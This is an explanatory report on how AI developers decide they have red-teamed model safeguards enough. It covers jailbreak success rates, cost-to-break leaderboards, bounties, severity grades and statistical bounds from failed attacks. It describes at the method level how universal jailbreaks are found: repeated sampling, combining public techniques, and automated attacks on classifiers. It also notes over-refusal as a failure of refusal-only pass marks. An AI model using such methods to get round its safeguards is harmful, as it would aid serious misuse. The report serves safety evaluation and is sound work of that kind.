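# When to stop red-teaming an AI system if later attackers will be stronger

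## What does it mean to have tested a safeguard enough?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its developer's consent, to find its weaknesses. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when modelling Soviet behaviour, and computer security later adopted it. AI companies now red-team their models before release. A 2023 US executive order defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found this definition strikingly vague. It leaves open which risks to look for, who should do the testing, what resources they should have, and whether red teaming suffices on its own.

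Red-teaming usually targets a safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards into three groups. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, apply when someone is already using the model. Access safeguards, such as account checks, keep dangerous people from reaching the model. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective over time. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new one for each request.

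Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. Gray Swan publishes such results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its November 2026 figures, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

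Testing leaves a residual risk, which is the chance of harm from weaknesses that the testers did not find or that repairs did not remove. A developer who declares a safeguard tested enough is judging that this risk is small enough to accept. That judgement is harder because later attackers may have more time, better methods and stronger AI than the testers had.

### Finding a weakness and not finding one

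Computer security had this problem long before language models. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes it as an asymmetry. People can observe that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation shows that a system is secure. A system with no known weakness may have none, or it may have one that nobody has found yet. Years of use without a break-in do not show which is true, because a break-in may still happen.

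One successful jailbreak is enough to prove a weakness, without any statistics. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof". A failed search shows only that one searcher found nothing. Here "searcher" means a tester or attacker together with their skill, tools, access and budget. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly change what a red team finds.

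In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. The successful attacks show that the first two models were vulnerable at the time. The other two results depend partly on the testers' skill and budget, so a more skilled or better-funded attacker could still break those models.

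A failed attack is some evidence that a model's risk is acceptable, and the strength of that evidence depends on the attacker. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates it from two rates: how often a procedure breaks unsafe models, and how often it breaks models whose risk is acceptable. Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It then fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the same campaign breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore doesn't show that a test is good if the attack also breaks most acceptable models.

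To estimate how often a procedure breaks unsafe models, the developer needs to test it on a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how well the procedure worked on them. Without that figure, nobody can tell how strongly a clean result indicates that a model is safe, however many prompts the testers tried.

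### More attempts, better methods, more capable AI

Later attackers can exceed the testers in three respects, and each needs its own evidence.

Repeating a request raises the success rate, because many models answer the same request differently on different tries. If each try is independent, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, as Chouldechova and colleagues calculated. They also put 160 requests from an earlier study to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, without a jailbreak, and drew 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for a single try. The comparison is rough, since the two studies did not use exactly the same judge and some of the requests were not really harmful. A success rate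 means little without the number of attempts, which is why the notation ASR@N gives the rate for an attacker who has N attempts at each request. Testers can measure this effect directly by repeating attempts and recording how the rate climbs.

Repeating the same attacks reveals little about methods that nobody has tried. New attack methods accumulate, and once they are published, people who could not have discovered them can use them. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and reported, in *Security Stress Test* (2026), that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A new method can defeat even a developer who has blocked all the known ones. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial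 techniques, and a good score is evidence about those techniques. To test a safeguard against uncommon ones, testers need attacks that the developer did not have when building it. Kaur recommends reporting the gap between success rates on known and on novel families of attack.

The AI that does the searching, or helps with it, also appears to be improving. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the AI Security Institute's most difficult cyber range to date, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This result concerns hacking and does not measure how much better these models are at finding jailbreaks. Measuring the effect on a particular safeguard requires running weaker and stronger AI searchers against it with the same budget and comparing what they find.

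### Accident and attack

Much testing in engineering concerns accidental failure, where inputs arrive by chance. A long run without failure is then good evidence that the system will keep working, as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose one input in a billion makes a model give dangerous help. If users sent inputs at random, a service with a million requests a day would see such a failure about once in three years. But an attacker who knows the input can produce the failure every time, so the risk from attackers depends far more on how hard the input is to find than on how often it comes up in ordinary use.

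Tests on inputs that arise by chance and tests on deliberately chosen inputs can't replace each other. Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. It is unknown whether they resemble real attacks because, as far as Kaur knows, no large collection of real attack traffic is public.

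A testable claim about a safeguard has to assume a limited attacker and say what the limits are. Herley quotes a textbook rule that sets no such limits: "An intruder must be expected to use any available means of penetration." If the rule is taken literally, no test can show that a system meets it, because nobody can observe that a break-in is impossible. The rule also overstates what attackers do, since real attackers have limited time, money and interest. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

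### What a complete claim states

A claim that others can check needs six parts: the harm, the searcher, the access, the budget, the tolerated risk and the period.

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the harm being tested for. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges from published studies to the same model outputs. On the same 520 answers from Llama 3, the success rate was 1.9% with one judge and 7.7% with another. The two judges also gave opposite results on whether Llama 3 or Llama 2 was more vulnerable, while human labels showed little difference between the models. Naming the harm also makes it clear which harms were not tested. Gaikwad (2026) observes in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that an attacker working within a test set can't find a harm the developers left out of it. In one current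 model, Gaikwad found harms that surfaced in non-English prompts and that English benchmarks missed.

Who tests a safeguard matters because different people look for different risks. In the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdsourced teams with limited time typically kept to risks where attacks were easy to find, so areas where attacks were harder to find may have gone untested. Subject experts prioritised other risks and explored them in more detail.

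What testers can find depends on their access as well as their skill. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between testing early and testing the finished product. Testers who get an early model without safeguards can learn about its raw abilities, but not about how well the finished product is protected. A pre-release version with safeguards may still lack the detection and policy enforcement of the public service. Testing the public service covers all of these protections, but by then users already have access to it.

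A budget can be measured in hours, attempts or money, and testers can easily overstate it. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run only one trial by Kaur's standard, because the prompts are not independent. Feffer and colleagues want developers to choose the tolerated risk before the exercise begins. A period is necessary because nobody could ever confirm a promise that a safeguard will hold with no end date. Models and attackers both change, so the end date may also need to serve as an expiry date.

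The phrase "extensively red-teamed" contains none of the six. With invented figures, a complete version might read:

> In November 2026, outside testers with doctorates in biology, 60 in all and working separately, tried to get version 3 of the model to give usable instructions for making any agent on a fixed list. Each had an ordinary paid account, 40 hours, $1,000 of model use, every jailbreak published by 1 November and the best AI assistants then on sale. Two independent specialists judged the answers, and no tester succeeded. The company tolerates at most a one-in-twenty chance that a single attacker with these means will succeed. It claims the safeguards will stay within this limit until 31 March 2027 if neither they nor the model change.

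A reader can dispute every part of this claim. Sixty independent failures support a limit of about one in twenty at the usual 95% confidence, but not one in a thousand. The claim does not cover an attacker who has 400 hours, a new method, or an assistant released in February. The end date depends on a forecast that attackers will resemble the November testers until March, and the test provides no evidence for that forecast. Published results are generally less specific than this claim. Across nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

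### Enough for which decision

Even a complete claim can be sufficient for one purpose and useless for another. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) gives the example of a model that once provides actionable help with building a chemical weapon. One verified instance may be enough for the developer to restrict access or add protection. A failure rate would add little to that decision, since the capability exists and its consequences could be severe. Nor can a low measured rate show that these measures are unnecessary, because it depends on the attackers' knowledge, strategy and budget. Rates are more useful for choosing between two versions of a filter, provided that both are tested against the same attacks and scored by the same judge.

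One successful attack settles a decision only when a single instance of the harm is unacceptable. For milder and more common harms, finding only one failure can be evidence that the model is safer. Suppose testers want to know whether a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. In 520 prompts, they would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower, so a single failure favours the lower rate.

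How much evidence is enough also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur calculates that a regulator who starts out undecided, and who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should ask for evidence that raises the odds of safety a hundredfold. A team deciding whether a prototype is ready for another week of internal trials can accept far less evidence. Palia and colleagues recommend that the record of either decision state the proposed action, the attack routes that nobody tested, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining uncertainty.

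## How do AI developers decide when to stop today?

AI developers publish more about how hard they searched for weaknesses than about why they stopped searching. Most of this information comes from system cards, documents that developers release alongside a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one part of the company's automated red teaming used computing equal to about 200,000 hours of work by an Nvidia A100 chip. The figure counts only the computing done by the model under attack, so the whole effort was larger. Much of the internal red teaming could also use the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders can't see. The searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. OpenAI then added protections against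 those jailbreaks.

Four private red-teaming firms attacked the same model and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model good at the task. OpenAI does not say whether the firms tested before or after it fixed the weaknesses it had found itself, so they may have failed partly because of those fixes. Its account of the firms' work also does not say how many testers took part, how many hours they spent or why they stopped when they did. Testing continues after release, so OpenAI is deciding when to release the model rather than when to stop testing it.

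Anthropic internally red-teamed Claude Fable 5's classifiers, the AI filters that detect and block dangerous requests. It then ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. According to XOOMAR, a technology blog, the bounty ran to more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. Google describes automated red teaming in which an internal team "constantly attacks Gemini in realistic ways". Because such a process has no natural end, a developer needs some other basis for setting a release date.

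Developers and their testers rely on five criteria, often several at once: a deadline or budget, a number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a minimum cost to break the system, a pass mark on a benchmark, and expert judgement.

### Deadlines and budgets

A fixed period is the easiest criterion to plan for and to report. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, gave the dates of its work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Even in this short period, SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production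 safeguards refused throughout.

A deadline's length may have nothing to do with the risk. SecureBio received updated versions of the model on 6 November, so it had at most a week to examine any changes OpenAI had made before the final report. A late repair may need more testing than a deadline allows, because it can open a new weakness or block only the exact attack that someone reported.

Prizes usually have deadlines too. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a bounty for GPT-5.5 in which OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get past five biological safety questions. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July and covered only the Codex Desktop application. Even if nobody had claimed the prize, the result would have provided little evidence about ChatGPT's website, where the safeguards might differ, or about people who value a working jailbreak at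 more than $25,000.

### Hours without a universal jailbreak

Counting the hours skilled people spend without success comes closer to measuring the effort an attacker would need. Hours can also show progress. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time it needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months.

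The 1,000 hours of the Fable 5 bounty are less reassuring than they look next to 7 hours, because the two figures measure different things. A hundred people who each spend ten hours may all try the same obvious ideas and give up at the same point, whereas one specialist who works for 1,000 hours can build on earlier failures. Reports of total hours should therefore also give the number of testers, their skill and the longest time any of them spent.

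The best-known test of this criterion involved Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a two-month private trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for about a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

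The public and private testers attacked different systems under different challenges, so the public did not necessarily find what the private testers had missed. The prototype refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical to use, and the public version was more permissive. Still, the episode shows that thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak on one version are poor evidence of how the next will hold up, even against a similar amount of effort. Attackers have also improved since then. In early 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against the constitutional classifiers.

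The criterion also depends on who decides what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. If a developer can decide this after seeing the attack, its count of clean hours is weaker evidence, because the developer can disqualify the attack that would have ended the run.

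### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures effort in money rather than hours. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tried 1,500 fixed attacks on each of four leading models. The team assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from a collection of mostly public techniques, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. The team first ran cheap trials on a few requests, and only the attacks that did well went on to the full set of 360 harmful requests. These covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

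| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost fell to $24 for cyber, Grok 4.5's weakest domain. All these prices are for an attacker who combines techniques blindly. Expertise raised the share of universal attacks from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the expert had not tailored the attacks to a particular model.

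Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" in the sense that none of these 1,500 attacks passed the 75% bar. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which can work better against the strongest safeguards but cost more to run. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

FAR.AI may also have missed many successful attacks of the kind it did try. Its techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and none of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded. If those attacks are a fair sample, then at 95% confidence the share of combinations that work is between zero and about 0.3%. The upper limit would mean some 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

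The scoring may also have missed some successful attacks. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judges against human labels, the judges missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. At the average rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the bar. The problem is probably smaller for strong attacks, since hundreds of them did clear the bar on the two weaker models. False alarms were rare (2.3%), so the judges' errors usually make the models look safer than they are.

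No confirmed universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with its production safeguards running appears to have become public between the July test and early December 2026. In September, however, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards, using prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. It refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks and 59% of the cybersecurity attacks. OpenAI's results are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's, which came from different attacks, but they suggest that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's protection comes from the filters around it. An attacker who got past those filters might meet little further resistance.

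The lack of public reports is weak evidence that nobody has found a working jailbreak, because a criminal would have no reason to announce one and honest researchers may not know where to report one. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies what they have found.

Cost is a useful stopping criterion because developers can compare it with what an attacker could afford, and outsiders can use it to rank models from different companies. But the $14,000 figure is for one search method with one toolkit in one month. A cheaper method or a published jailbreak would lower it immediately. It is also easy to set the minimum cost too low, since $14,000 would deter a bored teenager but not a state or a well-funded terrorist group.

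### Pass marks

FAR.AI also turned its tests into a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must withstand a set of known or easily discovered attacks, using defences that other developers already run. Failing shows that better engineering could have stopped the attack, but passing establishes much less. FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its result is "not a certificate of safety".

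Developers can easily repeat a benchmark to check that old weaknesses remain fixed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no score that the model had to reach. Part of the improvement comes from how OpenAI built the test, since prompts that attackers wrote to beat earlier models lower those models' scores. To guard against a model learning the test without becoming more robust, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate the training data.

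OpenAI's other jailbreak test lets attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and a model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed. Anyone setting a pass mark for this test would therefore have to specify the number of attempts.

Developers also want a model to allow harmless requests. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra with its biological safeguards, the model refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. A model that refuses everything would meet any pass mark based on refusals alone, so a sensible pass mark also limits unnecessary refusals.

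A red-teaming pass applies only to the model version tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in these two later models and had to adjust how readily they refuse high-risk requests.

### Expert judgement

Someone still has to weigh this evidence and decide. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it believed GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It was then still running a new wave of red teaming with its latest automated attackers. The system card appeared two days later.

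It makes sense to leave room for judgement because experts can consider how serious a jailbreak is, whether several weak layers protect each other, and whether the testers tried the right things. No benchmark score measures all of that. The judgement also had consequences in this case, since OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test the protections.

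Outsiders can't check OpenAI's decision. The company did not say publicly what result would have persuaded it to wait longer, so a reader can't tell how close the decision was. The people deciding also work for the company that earns money from the release. Their judgement may be sound, but a published threshold would make it easier to notice if commercial pressure had influenced that judgement.

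### Grading jailbreaks by severity

A stopping rule that treats every jailbreak alike would either block releases over trivial failures or leave each company to explain failures away. Grading jailbreaks by severity could avoid both problems. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a system that grades a jailbreak by the capabilities an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The system is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software.

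Anthropic had already published an early draft of such a scheme on 30 June, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The Forum's version may differ in its details, but the draft makes clear how a grade can work. Anthropic scores a cyber jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many kinds of task does it work?
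- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers may raise the final level, for instance when there is no quick fix, but not lower it.

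With grades like these, a developer could promise to release a model only after testers of a stated skill had spent 500 hours without a finding at level 3 or above. After any such finding, the developer would repair the flaw and restart the count. Lesser jailbreaks would go on a list for later repair without delaying the release. Setting the definitions beforehand would also help with disputes like the one over Fable 5, especially if someone outside the company did the grading.

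Anthropic already cites jailbreak severity as evidence for a release, reporting that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means the top level of the draft scale, testers may still have found jailbreaks one level down, which would also be serious.

A jailbreak's grade can change over time even if the model does not. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have received a high grade. Today the same jailbreak would get level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a reasonable way to judge how much danger one jailbreak adds, but it also means that the grade for jailbreaking a well-protected model falls if a competitor's model gives the same help to anyone who asks. Developers could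 then satisfy their stopping rules because safeguards elsewhere had become worse.

A jailbreak's severity grade can also rise if the jailbreak leaks. A technique that took months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, but would score the maximum on the day it leaked. A stopping rule should therefore use the grade a jailbreak would have if it became public. Grades also cover only the jailbreaks that testers find, so a severity scale can make a stopping rule more precise without making the search more thorough.

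### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to security theatre, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They objected to public assurances based on such a vaguely defined practice, but allowed that companies may use red teaming effectively in private.

Developers have responded to the argument more through their actions than by answering it directly. Failure First cites OpenAI's $25,000 bounty against the charge that red-teaming is theatre, and a public prize is harder to dismiss that way because outsiders can try to win it. Anthropic now lets researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. The SecureBio assessment is a stronger answer because outside testers found a real gap and OpenAI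 closed it before release, so the testing was useful regardless of what the company says about it in public.

The charge is stronger against the claim that a model has been tested enough. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, the technique behind all current language models. It aims to ensure that an attacker "would need to spend considerable time and effort" to find one. This goal is more honest than perfect security, and it would be testable if OpenAI specified how much time and effort. OpenAI doesn't, so neither 200,000 GPU-hours nor the failure of four firms can show whether the model has reached the goal.

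## What do thousands of failed attacks say about the attacks to come?

A later attacker may have several advantages, and extra attempts are the easiest to quantify. If a searcher's skill, tools, access and way of choosing attacks stay the same and only the number of attempts grows, a run of failures limits how often that searcher can expect to succeed in future.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long run of failures very unlikely, so a tester who sees such a run can rule out high values. By convention, testers rule out every value of p that would have produced the run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the 95% upper bound, and it satisfies

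(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a particular disaster in their own operations, provided they had more than 30 cases.

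After 3,000 independent failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is about 0.1%. If the true rate were that high, 1,000 further attempts would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of at least one success. So 3,000 failures don't rule out that an attacker with a third as many attempts would probably succeed.

The true rate may be far below the bound, and a clean run can't show how far. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye used in medical scans, known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye then caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk. If the new dye were as dangerous as the old one, there would still have been a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. A developer who replaces a filter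 that rarely failed has the same difficulty, because the old filter would probably also have got through a short test without failing.

The n in the formula must count independent attempts, and testers can easily inflate it by repeating prompts. Suppose the 3,000 failures came from trying 100 prompts 30 times each. If 3% of all such prompts worked every time, a sample of 100 would miss them all about 5% of the time, and repeating each prompt wouldn't change that. The upper bound on the share of prompts that work every time is then 3%, thirty times the 0.1% that 3,000 independent attempts would give. The rule also applies only if testers fix n in advance. If they stop whenever the results look good, they need other methods.

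### From a bound to a forecast

A developer may want to know how likely the next thousand attempts are to succeed, rather than how bad things could be. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but only from a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each value of p was before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n failures, the plausibility of each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)^n. Averaging the chance of N more failures, (1 − p)^N, over those values gives

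chance that N further attempts all fail = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

For one more attempt, this is a case of Laplace's rule of succession, which Zabell (1989) derives from the same prior. The table compares the two calculations after 3,000 failures.

| Further attempts | Chance of a success if p is at the 95% bound | Chance of a success from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 25% |
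| 3,000 | 95% | 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 77% |

The forecasts are lower because they average over all the success rates that fit the data, most of which are below the bound. After any number of failed attacks, the forecast chance that the same number of further attacks will all fail is about 50%.

Anthropic's two trials of its constitutional classifiers allow a rough check. If each person counts as one attempt, the 183 failures in the private trial put an upper bound of 1.6% on each person's chance of success. The formula then gives a 65% chance that at least one of the 339 people in the public trial would find a universal jailbreak, and one person did. That result should not have been surprising, even if Anthropic had left the system unchanged between the trials.

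These forecasts depend heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues show that the priors statisticians have proposed to represent ignorance give very different results when a test has produced no successes. The Jeffreys prior, a popular alternative to the uniform prior, puts more weight on success rates near 0 and 1. After 3,000 failures, it gives a 13% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts, about half the figure from the uniform prior. Other priors in the same family can bring the forecast arbitrarily close to zero.

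Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend using prior knowledge. For the new dye, they used a prior centred on the old dye's risk, which lowered the 95% limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. Past experience with AI safeguards is less reassuring, because the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested by 2025. A prior that treats most new safeguards as nearly unbreakable would need a good justification.

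They also warn that a cautious-looking bound can make a later calculation less cautious. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. When they used the rule of three for the test's false-alarm rate, her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8%. With their best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%. A company whose misuse monitor has never raised a false alarm could make the same mistake by assuming the highest false-alarm rate that fits the record. It would then take the first real alarm too lightly.

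### Why testing alone can't prove very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced the limits of what failure-free testing can show decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the requirement that critical aircraft systems have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

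Assuming no prior knowledge of a program's reliability, they found the same 50% chance as in the table. A program that has run for some period without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. To claim a 50% chance that it will run for a billion hours without failing, engineers would first need to watch it run that long without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

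Confidence from other sources can shorten the test, but then nearly all of the final confidence comes from those sources. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers test a program for 1,000 hours without failure and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. To conclude that, they need to have put the chance at about 46% before the test began. A developer who sees a few thousand attacks fail and infers that only one in a million would succeed is likewise relying mostly on what it already believed.

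Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, calculated how long it would take to see one failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000. They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years.

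AI models are closer to this exception than flight controls are, because a developer can run thousands of attempts at once and is limited by money instead of time. If each attempt costs one cent, including judging the answer, supporting a bound of one in a million takes three million failed attempts and $30,000. A bound of one in a billion takes $30 million, and a single successful attack would leave that bound unsupported. The count also restarts after a repair, because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount.

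*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisits its authors' earlier argument and finds it still valid. By then, cheaper computing let engineers simulate far more testing, so it mattered more whether the test equipment and the judge of the results were trustworthy. The paper also rejects the common claim that the earlier argument set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show, which depends on the system and the budget.

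FAR.AI's automated judges missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If those misses were random, they would only raise the upper bound on the attack success rate from 0.1% to 0.13% after 3,000 apparent failures. But if a judge always misses one kind of harmful answer, no number of attempts can establish an upper bound on how often attacks produce such answers.

One option is to require less reliability from any single part of the system. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never assumed safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which meant relying on separate safety mechanisms as well. AI developers do something similar when they put filters around a model that already refuses harmful requests. Two layers that each miss one attack in 1,000 would together miss one in a million, but only if their failures are unrelated. In experiments where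 separate teams wrote the same program, combining the versions helped much less than this calculation suggests, partly because inputs that made one version fail tended to be hard for the others. An attack that gets past a model may well be hard for its filter to catch too, so developers need to test the layers together.

### How close did the failed attacks come?

The rule of three treats all failures alike, but a prompt that a model would answer harmfully once in 200 tries is more worrying than one it would answer harmfully once in a billion, even if both failed in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to forecast successes that testers have not yet seen. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this probability by collecting many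 answers to the same query. If the unwanted behaviour is one specific answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the source that later queries will come from, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
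3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. The point for one query in 100,000 is the forecast for the worst query in a set of 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest values from many different distributions tend towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the top end of this plot nearly straight.

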